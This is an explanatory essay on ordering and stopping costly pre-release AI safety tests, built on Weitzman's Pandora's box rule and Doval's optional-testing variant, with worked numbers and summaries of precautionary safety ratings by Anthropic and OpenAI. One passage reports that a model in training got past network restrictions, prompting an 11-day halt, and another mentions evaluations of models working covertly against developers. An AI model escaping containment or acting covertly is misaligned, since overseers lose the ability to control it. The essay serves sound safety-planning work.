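# How to Order and Stop Costly Safety Tests Before an AI Release

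## The release decision, the cost of tests and a worked set of numbers

Before a company releases a new general-purpose AI model, one that can write text and code and operate other software, it usually tests the model for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Testers send it harmful requests, try to talk it past its restrictions, or set it tasks such as breaking into a practice computer network. The results help the company decide whether to release the model and with what protections. The dangers vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has separate chapters on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people's opinions, and loss of human control over AI systems. No developer can study all of these without limit, because every test takes money, staff and time that could go to other work, including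 other tests.

### What the developer decides

A *risk category* is one kind of danger, and a *safeguard* is a measure that reduces the harm from one category at a cost to the developer. Examples of safeguards include a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens and a rule that gives only vetted users access to a model's strongest hacking functions. The developer must decide which categories to test, in what order, and, after each result, whether to continue. For categories it leaves untested, it must choose whether to release the model with no further protection against them, add a safeguard without test evidence that it is needed, or hold the model back.

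Companies have added safeguards without proof that a model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's models must pass a safety review before they move from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet the company's standards. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow releases.

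Other industries have long had procedures for such choices. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, follow the usual stages: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, judging whether they are acceptable, and reducing them. They note that one purpose of this process is to rank ways to reduce risk so that resources go where they are most useful. They also find that the science of the most advanced AI systems lacks a stable consensus. To make a ranking, a developer needs information about each category and has to pay for tests to get it.

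### What a test uses up

Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as combining automated tests that run at scale with deeper assessments by experts and outside researchers. Automated tests are cheap because they use mainly computing power, while expert assessments need people, often for months.

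A recent agreement gives an idea of the upper end of testing costs. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models work covertly against their developers, is to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This covers more than one pre-release test, since the team will also examine training and the company's internal use of models. The outside team's salaries are only part of the cost. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's undertaking to supply the assessors with tools, computing power and access to its own researchers, who will have to explain the context. A search turned up no published price for the computing power.

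Tests also take calendar time. In the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that the law require a fixed period of testing before a company may use a new model internally, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. This is one person's proposal, and no company follows it, but there is a good reason for the longer period: some problems, such as those that arise when many copies of a model work together or when a task runs for a long time, are hard to bring out in a short test. Extra staff would not necessarily shorten the tests needed to find them.

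Time spent on safety delays everything that depends on the model. After a model in training got past network restrictions on 20 September 2026, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The halt was a response to an incident, and no release test explains its length, so it shows only how long a delay a large developer has recently accepted. A week's delay sets a developer back more if its rivals keep working than if they also pause. OpenAI says that its pause for safety work hurt its competitive position, and that it made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

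The simplest models combine all this into one number per test, the *test cost*, and add up the numbers. Adding is roughly right for expert hours and computing power, but it can be quite wrong for delay. Two teams that work in parallel for three weeks delay the release by three weeks, not six. If the law set a waiting period, any test that fitted inside it would add labour and computing but no delay.

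### Three objectives

How a developer should allocate its testing effort depends on what it wants to find out. If it has the resources for one more safeguard, it only needs to find the category where that safeguard would do the most good. Once it learns that this category is biological misuse, it doesn't need to know whether manipulation or cyber misuse comes second.

Or it may want to know whether *any flaw blocks release*. Each test then ends in a pass or a fail, and one fail settles the question. A review that a model must pass before it can move on is close to this.

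A developer may also want to compare the *total risk* with a limit. Every category then counts, and a low reading in one can make up for a high reading in another. The economist Laura Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, describes a related model by Klabjan, Olszewski and Wolinsky, in which a buyer values an object at the sum of its attributes and may accept it without examining all of them.

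The same test results can meet the limit for each category but exceed the limit for the total. Suppose tests put the danger in each of three categories at 4, any single category above 5 blocks release, and the developer tolerates a total of 10. No category blocks release, but the total of 12 is too high. The developer can't decide where to add a safeguard from these results alone, because that depends on how much harm the safeguard would prevent, and the available safeguards may do little about a very dangerous category.

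### The running example

In this example, a team has time to finish one extra safeguard programme before release, and can direct it at cyber misuse (A), manipulation (B) or biological misuse (C). The value of choosing a category is the *harm averted*, which the team does not know until it tests that category. Before each test, the team has a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible results, perhaps from experience with earlier models or from expert judgement.

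| Risk category | Harm averted, with probabilities | Mean | Test cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cyber misuse | 1 (0.25), 2 (0.5), 5 (0.25) | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| B, manipulation | 0 (0.5), 3 (0.5) | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| C, biological misuse | 0 (2/3), 1.75 (17/60), 10 (1/20) | about 1.0 | 0.25 |

A is the safe choice. Even its worst result averts some harm, and it has the highest mean. B averts either nothing or a fair amount. C most likely averts nothing, but it has a one in twenty chance of averting twice as much as A's best result. Each test reveals exactly how much harm its category averts, and a result in one category gives no information about the others. The team can test one category, see the result and then decide what to do next, and it can always go back to a category it tested earlier.

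The numbers are illustrative, not measurements of a real model. They come from Doval's example, which built on one by Postl, of a student who has offers from three schools and can visit each, at a cost, before choosing. The only change is that category C has a middle value of 1.75, while the third school in Doval's example has 1.5. With 1.5, two testing orders would tie once the team had seen that value, and the change makes one of them strictly better.

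The student example derives from Pandora's problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman described in 1979. A searcher faces closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a cost to open, and wants the best prize after subtracting the cost of opening boxes. In Weitzman's version she may only take a box that she has opened. The equivalent rule for a release decision is *mandatory testing*, under which the team may only choose a category it has tested. Doval drops this requirement, which gives *optional testing*, where the team may also direct its programme at an untested category. (In the literature, the two rules are called obligatory and nonobligatory inspection.) *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Kleinberg, 2019) illustrates the difference with a firm that is hiring. The firm can give every candidate an interview or an internship, but if the evidence for one of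 them is strong enough, it may do better to skip that expense and make an offer.

A query of the main preprint server for computer science on 4 December 2026 found no paper that applies the optional version to AI release testing. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023), a survey of the field, gives hiring and the choice of a university as examples but does not mention release tests. A single query could easily have missed relevant work, because Beyhaghi and Cai note that researchers on wireless networks, stochastic testing and search theory each introduced the optional model independently, under different names.

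The example is simpler than a real release decision in two ways. First, it assumes that tests reveal exact values, which real tests do not. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has warned that decisions on launch and safeguards can depend on how good the tests are. Second, the team needs to know how well the safeguard works as well as what the model can do, since the harm averted depends on both.

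The common scale is harder to defend, because it puts fraud by hackers, manipulated opinion, deaths from a pathogen and the developer's expenses into the same units. That assumption is disputed, and the results depend heavily on it. Suppose someone thinks a biological catastrophe would be ten times worse than the table assumes, and replaces the 10 for C with 100. The mean for C rises from about 1.0 to about 5.5, and C overtakes A as the best untested choice, though nobody has learned anything new about the model. The example also uses averages, so it treats a one-in-twenty chance of averting 10 as equal to averting 0.5 for certain. A team that cared above all about avoiding the worst case would not treat them as equal. Finally, the developer pays for the test while most of the harm falls on other people, so a developer that considered only its own accounts would set the test cost much higher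 relative to the harm.

Still, a team that can finish only one programme weighs these harms against each other when it chooses, even if it doesn't write the weights down. If it does write the numbers down, someone else can at least change the 10 and see how that affects the result.

### When a test is worth paying for

The team's *fallback* is the value of the best option it already has if testing stops now. It starts at 0, the value of running no extra programme. If the team tests B and finds a value of 3, the fallback becomes 3. A *stopping rule* determines, after each result, whether the team tests further. A simple rule, though not necessarily a good one, is to stop as soon as any category is found to have a value of 3 or more.

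A test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Take category A alone under optional testing and write X for its unknown harm averted, μ for the mean of X, z for the fallback and c for the test cost. Without the test, the team takes the larger of z and μ. With it, the team sees X and takes the larger of z and X. The value of the test is the difference between the two, on average:

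value of the test = E[max(X, z)] − max(μ, z)

Here E stands for the average over the prior. The team should pay for the test if this value exceeds c. For A, with its mean of 2.5, the value depends heavily on the fallback:

| Fallback | Average without the test | Average with the test, before its cost | Value of the test | Worth 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | No |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.625 | 0.125 | No |
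| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.125 | 0.625 | Yes |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.625 | 0.125 | No |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | No |

With a fallback of 0, the team will choose A whatever the test finds, because even the worst result beats 0. With a fallback of 6, it will never choose A. In both cases the test is wasted, however uncertain the team is about cyber misuse. At 1.5, the team would switch to the fallback only if X turned out to be 1, and it would then gain 0.5. This happens a quarter of the time, so the average gain is 0.125, half of what the test costs. At 2.5, the team is indifferent between A and the fallback before testing, and the test helps most. Testing becomes worthwhile at a fallback somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5, which Doval calls the backup value, and stops being worthwhile at one between 2.5 and 4.5, which she calls the reservation value.

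If testing is mandatory and the fallback is worth 0, the team cannot choose A without the test and gets 0. With the test, it gets 2.5 on average, minus the test's cost of 0.25. The test is then well worth its cost, even though its result still would not change the team's choice, because the team needs the test to be allowed to choose A. A rule that requires a developer to test before acting can therefore make it spend money on a test with no value as information. Such a rule may have other merits, for instance when outsiders do not trust the developer's prior.

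If the team tests none of the three categories, it directs the programme at A and averts 2.5 on average. If it tests all three, it can pick the one with the highest value, which averages about 3.38, but the tests cost 0.75 and leave about 2.63. Testing everything therefore beats testing nothing by only about 0.13, roughly half the cost of a single test. One reason the gain is so small is that the team pays for results it cannot use. When C turns out to be worth 10, no result for A or B can beat it, so the 0.50 spent on testing them is wasted.

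## Order and stopping when every category must be tested first

Even when testing is mandatory, a developer can stop at any point and use the best category it has found so far, without testing the rest. After each result, it decides whether to continue and, if so, which category to test next. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem with a rule that fits in two sentences.

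Under mandatory testing, the running example is a case of Weitzman's Pandora's problem, with risk categories in place of boxes. Weitzman had in mind job seekers, shoppers comparing prices, and research departments choosing among technologies that would serve the same purpose. The research department is closest to the release decision because it spends money investigating several options and uses only one.

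The direct way to find the best policy is to work backwards from the last test. Write y for the fallback, S for the set of untested categories, and V(S, y) for the average value of acting optimally from that point on. Then

V(S, y) = max{ y, max over i in S of ( −cᵢ + E[V(S without i, max(y, Xᵢ))] ) }

The first term is the value of stopping now. The second is the value of running the best available test and deciding optimally afterwards. Because the results are independent, y is all the team needs to remember about the tests it has already run.

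Three categories take a few minutes to work out by hand, but the number of cases grows quickly. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg point out that n boxes with s possible values each produce sⁿ possible histories, so ten categories with three results each produce 59,049. Weitzman showed that the searcher can ignore nearly all of these histories and compute one number for each box.

### The reservation value

Suppose the team has a fallback of y and only one category left to test. Testing changes its average value by E[max(X − y, 0)] − c, the average amount by which the result exceeds the fallback, less the test cost. This gain shrinks as the fallback rises, and at one particular fallback it is exactly zero. That fallback is the category's *reservation value*, z:

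c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

From here on, z always means the reservation value and y the current fallback. For category A, only the result 5 exceeds a fallback between 2 and 5, so the equation is 0.25 = 0.25 × (5 − z) and z is 4. The other two work the same way:

| Risk category | Mean | Equation for z | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, biological misuse | about 1.0 | 0.25 = 0.05 × (10 − z) | 5 |
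| A, cyber misuse | 2.5 | 0.25 = 0.25 × (5 − z) | 4 |
| B, manipulation | 1.5 | 0.25 = 0.5 × (3 − z) | 2.5 |

Weitzman also interprets the reservation value as what a searcher could expect to net from an unlimited supply of boxes of one type and nothing else. If the team had endless copies of category C, it would keep testing until one showed 10. That would take 20 tests on average and cost 5, leaving 5. With copies of A, it would take four tests on average and cost 1, leaving 4.

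### The rule and the running example

Under Weitzman's rule, any test the team runs is on the untested category with the highest reservation value, and the team stops as soon as the best result found exceeds the reservation value of every untested category. This is an *index rule* because each category's reservation value depends on that category alone. Adding or removing a category therefore does not change the reservation values of the others.

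In the running example, the team tests C first, although C has the lowest mean. If C's result is 10, the team stops, because 10 exceeds A's 4 and B's 2.5. If C's result is 0 or 1.75, the team tests A. If A's result is 5, the team stops. Otherwise the best result so far is at most 2, which is below B's 2.5, so the team tests B and then takes the best of the three.

The value of this policy follows by working backwards. When only B is left and the fallback is y, testing B is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × y − 0.25. Averaging over the results of A, and subtracting the cost of testing A, gives 2.5625 if C showed 0 and about 2.656 if C showed 1.75. The value at the start is therefore

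−0.25 + 0.05 × 10 + (17/60) × 2.656 + (2/3) × 2.5625 ≈ 2.711

Other policies do worse, though not by much:

| Policy under mandatory testing | Average harm averted, net of test costs |
|---|---|
| Weitzman's rule: C, then A, then B | 2.711 |
| A first, then Weitzman's rule for the other two | 2.698 |
| B first, then Weitzman's rule for the other two | 2.639 |
| Test all three whatever the results | 2.627 |

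With these numbers, Weitzman's rule always picks the category that the team would have chosen after testing all three. Its gain over testing everything averages about 0.084, a third of the cost of one test, and comes entirely from skipping tests. With other numbers, the rule can miss the best category because it stops when the chance of finding something better is not worth the cost of another test.

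Doval explains why A should come before B when those two are the only options and the fallback is 0. If the team starts with B, it will always go on to test A, even after B shows 3, because a one in four chance of gaining 2 is worth 0.5 and testing A costs only 0.25. If the team starts with A, it can skip B whenever A shows 5, which saves B's fee without changing the final choice.

Choosing between C and A for the first test matters much less. The difference is 0.0125, a twentieth of the cost of one test, so a team unsure which to run first would lose little by guessing, provided it stopped at the right moments afterwards.

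Selective testing has also produced savings when applied to AI systems. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses reservation values to decide which of several AI models should answer a question when accurate forecasts of each model's performance cost money. Across three sets of tasks, the method chose models as well as a method that bought accurate forecasts for every model, while buying far fewer forecasts. It can also select a model without buying its forecast, so the experiments do not test Weitzman's rule in its original form.

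### Why a worse-looking option can go first

Weitzman's example illustrates the same point as category C, even though every ordinary criterion favours the other option. A research department can develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use at most one of them. It discounts future money at an interest rate of 10 per cent per period.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
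| Duration | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 (0.5) or 55 (0.5) | 240 (0.2) or 0 (0.8) |
| Value if it is the only project | 55.5 | 19.7 |

A department that starts with omega and then acts optimally can expect 56.3, against 55.9 if it starts with alpha, even though alpha is cheaper and faster, with a higher average, a better worst case and less variance. If omega succeeds, the department never has to pay for alpha. If it starts with alpha and finds 100, it stops and gives up the chance of 240. If it finds 55, it has to go on to omega anyway.

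The gap of 0.4 is small because the delay greatly reduces omega's value. Beyhaghi and Cai work the example without interest, which gives reservation values of 140 for omega and 70 for alpha and an expected value of 78 for the optimal policy. Without interest, starting with alpha would yield 75, since the department would go on to omega whatever alpha's result.

Only results above z enter the equation for z. If the 1 and the 2 in category A both became 0, A's reservation value would still be 4 and the team would test in the same order. The team would be worse off on average, because A would be a poorer choice when nothing better turned up. Weitzman explains that the team can test a category at any time, so the only reason to test it *now* is the chance of a result high enough to end the search. That chance does not depend on how bad the low results are.

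A wider spread of results raises a category's priority for the same reason. Take three categories, each with a mean of 2.5 and a test cost of 0.25. The first is certain to avert 2.5, so its reservation value is 2.25. The second, category A, has results ranging from 1 to 5 and a reservation value of 4. The third has an even chance of averting 0 or 5, and its reservation value is 4.5. Economists call the change from A to the third category a mean-preserving spread, and Weitzman proved that such a spread never lowers the reservation value when everything else stays the same.

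When a test has only two outcomes, a success worth R with probability p and a failure worth 0, the equation has a simple solution as long as the test is worth its cost on average:

z = (pR − c)/p = R − c/p

The term c/p is the average cost of testing copies of the category until one succeeds. If every success is worth the same R, the formula reduces to testing categories in order of probability of success per unit of cost, highest first. The formula also works for all three categories in the running example when R is the category's best result, because none of the category's other results exceeds its z.

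C could easily lose first place. If the chance of the result 10 were 4 per cent instead of 5, z would be 10 − 0.25/0.04 = 3.75, and A would go first. If testing C cost 0.50 instead of 0.25, its reservation value would fall to about 1.49 and it would go last. The short formula doesn't apply in that case because the middle result of 1.75 also exceeds z. A developer probably knows the chance of a rare, very dangerous result less well than anything else in its prior, and biological tests may well cost more than the others because they need experts. But replacing the 10 with 100 would raise C's reservation value to 95 and put it first for almost any testing cost.

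Delay has a strong effect too. In Weitzman's full model each test takes time, and a factor β, at most 1, shrinks everything the searcher collects afterwards. The equation becomes

c = β × E[max(X − z, 0)] − (1 − β) × z

The running example sets β to 1. If C's test took long enough to reduce the value of the eventual programme by 5 per cent, C's reservation value would drop from 5 to about 2.3, below that of B. The team would suffer the delay in all cases and benefit from the rare result in only one case out of twenty. (Weitzman notes that 1 − β can also stand for the chance that the investigation itself causes an accident and ends the search.)

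Picking whichever test would improve the current position most if it were the last one, instead of the test with the highest reservation value, can put tests in the wrong order. Scully and Terenin (2025) give an example in *The Gittins Index*. A searcher already holds a reward of 10 and can open two more boxes for a fee of 1 each. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and both are otherwise empty. If she could open only one box, the first would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But she will open the other box if the one she opens first is empty, so starting with the second box yields 11.4 on average, while starting with the first yields 11.3. The reservation values, 13 for the second box and 12 for the first, give the right order. Scully and Terenin add that in other cases the loss from looking only one step ahead can be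 arbitrarily large.

For the three release categories, a team using this shortcut would test A first, then B, then C, and would get about 2.689. That is better than testing everything and only 0.022 below the optimum.

### Why no policy does better

Weitzman proved his rule by induction. He assumed the rule was optimal for some number of closed boxes, added one more, and supposed that the searcher opened box k first although box j had a higher reservation value. He then constructed a policy that opened j first and showed, with a good deal of algebra, that its expected value was higher. The proof does little to explain why the reservation value is the right number.

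*Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl, 2016) gives a more intuitive argument, using an idea from financial options. The paper studies auctions in which bidders must pay to learn what an item is worth to them. Suppose an investor offers to pay for the test of category A and in return receives everything above 4 if the team chooses A. The investor pays 0.25 for a one in four chance of receiving 1, so the deal breaks even on average as long as the team always chooses A when the test shows 5. The team no longer pays for the test but never gets more than 4 from A.

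Under this arrangement, each category is worth its *capped value*, κ = min(X, z), and the tests are free for the team. If the team sees a result of 5 for A and then chooses something else, the break-even condition fails because nobody collects the excess the investor paid for. A team that pays for its own tests bears that loss.

To turn this into a proof, let Tᵢ be 1 if the team tests category i and 0 if not, and let Sᵢ be 1 if the team chooses it. Category i then contributes SᵢXᵢ − Tᵢcᵢ. By the definition of the reservation value, the cost cᵢ equals the average of max(Xᵢ − zᵢ, 0). The team decides whether to test i before it sees Xᵢ, and the other results carry no information about Xᵢ, so the one can replace the other in the average. Mandatory testing means that Sᵢ is never larger than Tᵢ. Hence

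E[SᵢXᵢ − Tᵢcᵢ] = E[SᵢXᵢ − Tᵢ max(Xᵢ − zᵢ, 0)] ≤ E[Sᵢ(Xᵢ − max(Xᵢ − zᵢ, 0))] = E[Sᵢκᵢ]

The two sides are equal only if the team chooses a category whenever its test result is above its reservation value. Under any policy, the team chooses at most one category, so the total over all categories cannot exceed the average of the *highest* capped value.

Weitzman's rule reaches the limit for two reasons. First, the team never wastes an excess. It tests categories in descending order of z, so a result above its own category's z is also above every remaining z, and the team stops and takes it. Second, the team always ends with the category that has the highest capped value. An untested category cannot have a higher one, because its capped value is at most its z, and the team stopped only when its best result exceeded that z. A category tested earlier cannot have a higher one either, because a result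 high enough to produce it would have ended the search sooner.

In the running example, capping turns A's 5 into 4, B's 3 into 2.5 and C's 10 into 5, and leaves the other results as they are. The highest of the three capped values then has this distribution:

| Highest capped value | When it occurs | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | C shows 10 | 0.0500 | 0.2500 |
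| 4 | A shows 5, C does not show 10 | 0.2375 | 0.9500 |
| 2.5 | B shows 3, A and C are below their top results | 0.3563 | 0.8906 |
| 2 | A shows 2, B shows 0, C does not show 10 | 0.2375 | 0.4750 |
| 1.75 | A shows 1, B shows 0, C shows 1.75 | 0.0354 | 0.0620 |
| 1 | A shows 1, B and C show 0 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

The contributions add up to 2.711, the value found earlier by working backwards.

The same accounting explains the other policies' losses. A team that tests everything wastes an excess of 0.5 whenever B shows 3 but A or C shows its top result, for an average loss of 0.072. It also wastes an excess of 1 when A shows 5 and C shows 10, which adds an average loss of 0.0125. These two losses account for its total shortfall of 0.084. A team that starts with A and stops at 5 wastes no excess, but one time in twenty it passes over a C with a capped value of 5 for an A with a capped value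 of 4.

### The Gittins index

The reservation value is a special case of the *Gittins index*, an older and more general quantity named after the statistician John Gittins. The index solves problems in which someone has several projects and can advance only one at a time, while the others wait unchanged. The best-known example is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines and learns about each one only by playing it. A project's index is the guaranteed payment that would make someone indifferent between taking the payment and working on the project. The optimal policy is always to advance the project with the highest index.

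Chen and Urgun (2026), in *Schedules and Prioritization*, derive Weitzman's rule from a general index theorem by treating a box as a project that resolves all its uncertainty in one step. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg report that the Gittins theorem came first, that Weitzman reached his result independently, and that researchers noticed the connection only later. The capped-value argument also has roots in this literature. Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, proved the general theorem without the option swapping that proofs like Weitzman's rely on, and Kleinberg and colleagues relate their capped value to a quantity in Weber's proof.

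The connection helps with tests with several stages. A developer might begin with a cheap automated test for biological misuse and bring in experts only if the result is worrying. Weitzman noted that his model left out such pay-as-you-go research. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a later solution by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which the searcher recalculates a box's reservation value after each stage and always continues with the box that has the highest value. The rule remains optimal if she completes every stage for a box before choosing it.

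### Weitzman's own list of limits

Weitzman called many of his assumptions unrealistic and warned that his rule does not generalise readily. It does still hold when the cost of a test is uncertain, as long as that cost varies independently of everything else and the searcher uses its average.

A limit on the number of tests is more serious because it can reverse the order. If the department in Weitzman's example could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha, even though omega goes first when both are possible. The order also reverses in the running example, where a team with time for only one test should pick A, which nets 2.25 on average, over C, which nets about 0.75. Weitzman expected a binding time limit to have a similar effect and to shift the search towards safer options.

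He thought risk aversion would shift the order the same way, but the release decision complicates this. A team that disliked variation in the harm it averts would move C down the list, but one that disliked large harms would move C up, because an unprotected release would do the most damage when C shows 10.

He also assumed that the searcher gains nothing until the search ends. If a project provides some benefit during the search, a cheap and modest one may deserve to go first even though it is unlikely to be the final choice. An example would be a safeguard that protected the developer's own staff during testing. His list also includes options that appear during the search, such as a danger nobody had thought of, and options that the searcher cannot return to after passing them over.

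Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for AI models, since one general ability can make a model dangerous in several ways. If a strong result for cyber misuse makes a strong result for biological misuse more likely, the other results carry information about Xᵢ, and the replacement step in the capped-value proof no longer holds. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favour a box whose contents are highly informative about the others, but he saw no simple rule for doing so. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2025) reports that this is still largely the situation in the general case.

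Weitzman also left out parallel tests, which a developer with several teams would normally run. *Batched Pandora's Box* (2026) models searchers who open boxes in groups of limited size and pay a set-up cost for each group. Waiting for a whole group of results removes some chances to stop early, and in the running example stopping early produced the entire gain over testing everything.

Weitzman hoped that something like his rule would remain part of any optimal policy for parallel and pay-as-you-go research, though he admitted that this might be wishful thinking. The solution for tests in stages supports him. But when boxes have deadlines, a searcher who opens them in Weitzman's order can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) shows this with two boxes whose reservation values are 1 and slightly more than 1.

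## Safeguarding one category without testing it

If testing is optional and the team is considering only cyber misuse (A), it can safeguard the category without testing it, test it first, or leave it alone and keep the fallback. Doval fully solved this one-category problem using two numbers. Those two numbers are not enough when several categories are untested (see the next section).

### The two cutoffs

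One of the numbers is the reservation value, z, the fallback value above which testing the category is not worth the cost. The other is the *backup value*, b, the fallback value at which the team is indifferent between testing the category and choosing it untested.

Suppose the team is about to choose A without a test. A test helps only if the result turns out to be lower than the fallback, because the team then switches to the fallback and gains the difference. The average gain is E[max(y − X, 0)], which grows as the fallback y rises. At the backup value it equals the test cost:

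c = E[max(b − X, 0)]

For A, only the result 1 lies below a fallback between 1 and 2, so the equation is 0.25 = 0.25 × (b − 1) and b is 2. The same calculation for the other two categories gives the following rule, where each row treats its category as the only one available:

| Risk category | Choose it untested if the fallback is at most | Test it if the fallback is between | Keep the fallback if it is at least |
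|---|---|---|---|
| A, cyber misuse | 2 | 2 and 4 | 4 |
| B, manipulation | 0.5 | 0.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C, biological misuse | 0.375 | 0.375 and 5 | 5 |

For example, if the fallback is worth 3, testing A yields 3.25 on average after subtracting the test cost, compared with 3 for keeping the fallback and 2.5 for choosing A untested.

Mandatory testing wastes the full fee on A when the fallback is anywhere from 0 to 1. The waste shrinks as the fallback rises above 1 and disappears at 2, because at 2 or higher the team would not choose A untested even if it could.

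A mean-preserving spread raises the reservation value and lowers the backup value. The category with an even chance of averting 0 or 5 has a backup value of 0.5, compared with 2 for A. A higher test cost brings the two cutoffs closer together. If A's test cost 0.625, both cutoffs would equal A's mean of 2.5, and at any higher cost the test would not be worth running, whatever the fallback. Doval proves that a searcher can ignore the test of any such category, even when other categories are available.

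The name "backup value" comes from a property that matters more when there are other categories. By the definitions of the two cutoffs, raising every result of A below 2 to 2 increases the average by exactly the test cost, and lowering every result above 4 to 4 reduces it by the same amount, so the mean stays at 2.5. A team that takes A untested therefore gets the same result, on average, as one guaranteed at least 2 and capped at 4.

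### A danger that is either present or absent

Developers' safety rules seldom use a scale of harm averted. They usually set a threshold, and the developer has to decide whether a model has crossed it. The calculation then becomes simpler. Let p be the probability that the danger is present, L the loss if it is present and the developer does nothing, and s the cost of a safeguard that removes it, with s less than L. A perfect test costs c. The average cost of each choice is:

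- pL for leaving the danger alone,
- s for safeguarding untested,
- c + ps for testing and adding the safeguard only if the danger is present.

Testing is the cheapest choice only if c is below both p(L − s) and (1 − p)s. The quantity p(L − s) is what the test saves a developer that would otherwise have done nothing, since with probability p it pays s instead of losing L. The quantity (1 − p)s is what the test saves a developer that would otherwise have added the safeguard, since with probability 1 − p it finds that it doesn't need one. In terms of p, testing pays when

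c/(L − s) < p < 1 − c/s

With L = 100, s = 10 and c = 2, the range runs from about 0.022 to 0.8:

| Probability of danger | Leave alone | Safeguard untested | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 2.1 | Leave alone |
| 0.05 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | Test |
| 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | Test |
| 0.50 | 50 | 10 | 7 | Test |
| 0.90 | 90 | 10 | 11 | Safeguard untested |

The test is most valuable at p = s/L, here 0.1, where leaving the danger alone and safeguarding it have the same expected cost. The test saves 9 at that point, before subtracting its own cost. A test that costs 9 or more therefore gives no net saving at any probability.

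This is Doval's problem in different units. The safeguard costs s, so its net value is L − s with probability p and −s otherwise, while the fallback, doing nothing, is worth 0. The backup value is c/(1 − p) − s and the reservation value is L − s − c/p. The developer should test when 0 lies between them.

A larger loss changes only the lower limit of the range. If L rises from 100 to 1,000, the lower limit falls from 0.022 to about 0.002, but the upper limit stays at 0.8 because it does not depend on L. Severity is therefore a good reason to test for a danger or safeguard against it, but not a reason to prefer safeguarding without a test. That choice depends on how likely the danger is and how the test cost compares with the safeguard cost.

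A weak safeguard also affects only the lower limit. If the safeguard removes half the loss, leaving the danger alone becomes relatively more attractive, so testing is worthwhile from p = 0.05 instead of 0.022. The upper limit is still 0.8, because a developer that finds no danger saves the same 10 however well the safeguard works.

### Four ratings without proof

A *precautionary rating* is a developer's decision to treat a model as if it had crossed a danger threshold without establishing that it has. Anthropic and OpenAI made several such decisions in 2025 and 2026. In each case, the company had tested the model for that danger or had outside test results, but the results were inconclusive.

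**Claude Opus 4, May 2025.** Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets protection levels, called AI Safety Levels, according to a model's dangerous capabilities. A model needs level 3 (ASL-3) if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had set 2.8 as the highest ratio it would consider an acceptable risk.

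The result was inside the limit, but with groups this small and a margin of 13 percentage points on each score, Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. Results from other tests were mixed. The model scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.8 that Anthropic treated as a sign of danger, and 0.72 on another, in a middle range where more evaluation was needed. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte saw substantially more risk in parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

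Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block some of them, slower monitoring afterwards, rewards for people who report ways round the defences, and exemptions for vetted users. The company also tightened the security of the model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal to run the model without its protections. It expected the classifiers to use moderate extra computing power and to block some legitimate requests. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, reached a ratio of 1.70 in the trial and stayed at ASL-2.

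**ChatGPT agent, July 2025.** This OpenAI product could browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports at least seven kinds of biological evaluation, including written questions, laboratory troubleshooting and work with outside experts. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature. It answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Seven experts spent three to five hours each with a version without refusal training, and saw substantial potential to help people with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

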